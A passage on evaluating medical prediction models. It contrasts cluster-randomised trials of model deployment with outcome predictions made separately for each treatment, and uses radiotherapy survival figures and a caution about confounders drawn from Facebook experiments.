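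Both medical papers recommend cluster-randomised trials, which randomly assign doctors or hospitals to use a model or not, then compare patients' outcomes rather than the accuracy of the predictions. In the radiotherapy example, about 400 per 1,000 patients would survive where doctors used the model and 500 where they didn't, regardless of the model's AUC. Such a trial measures the effect of deploying the model, but it can take years, and the model may be out of date by the time it ends.

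Another approach is to predict each patient's outcome separately for each treatment, so doctors can see that radiotherapy raises survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours. Researchers can train such a model on data from a randomised trial, or on ordinary records, but only if they have measured every important confounder. The Facebook experiments are a reason to be careful, because more than 5,000 features per user were not enough.
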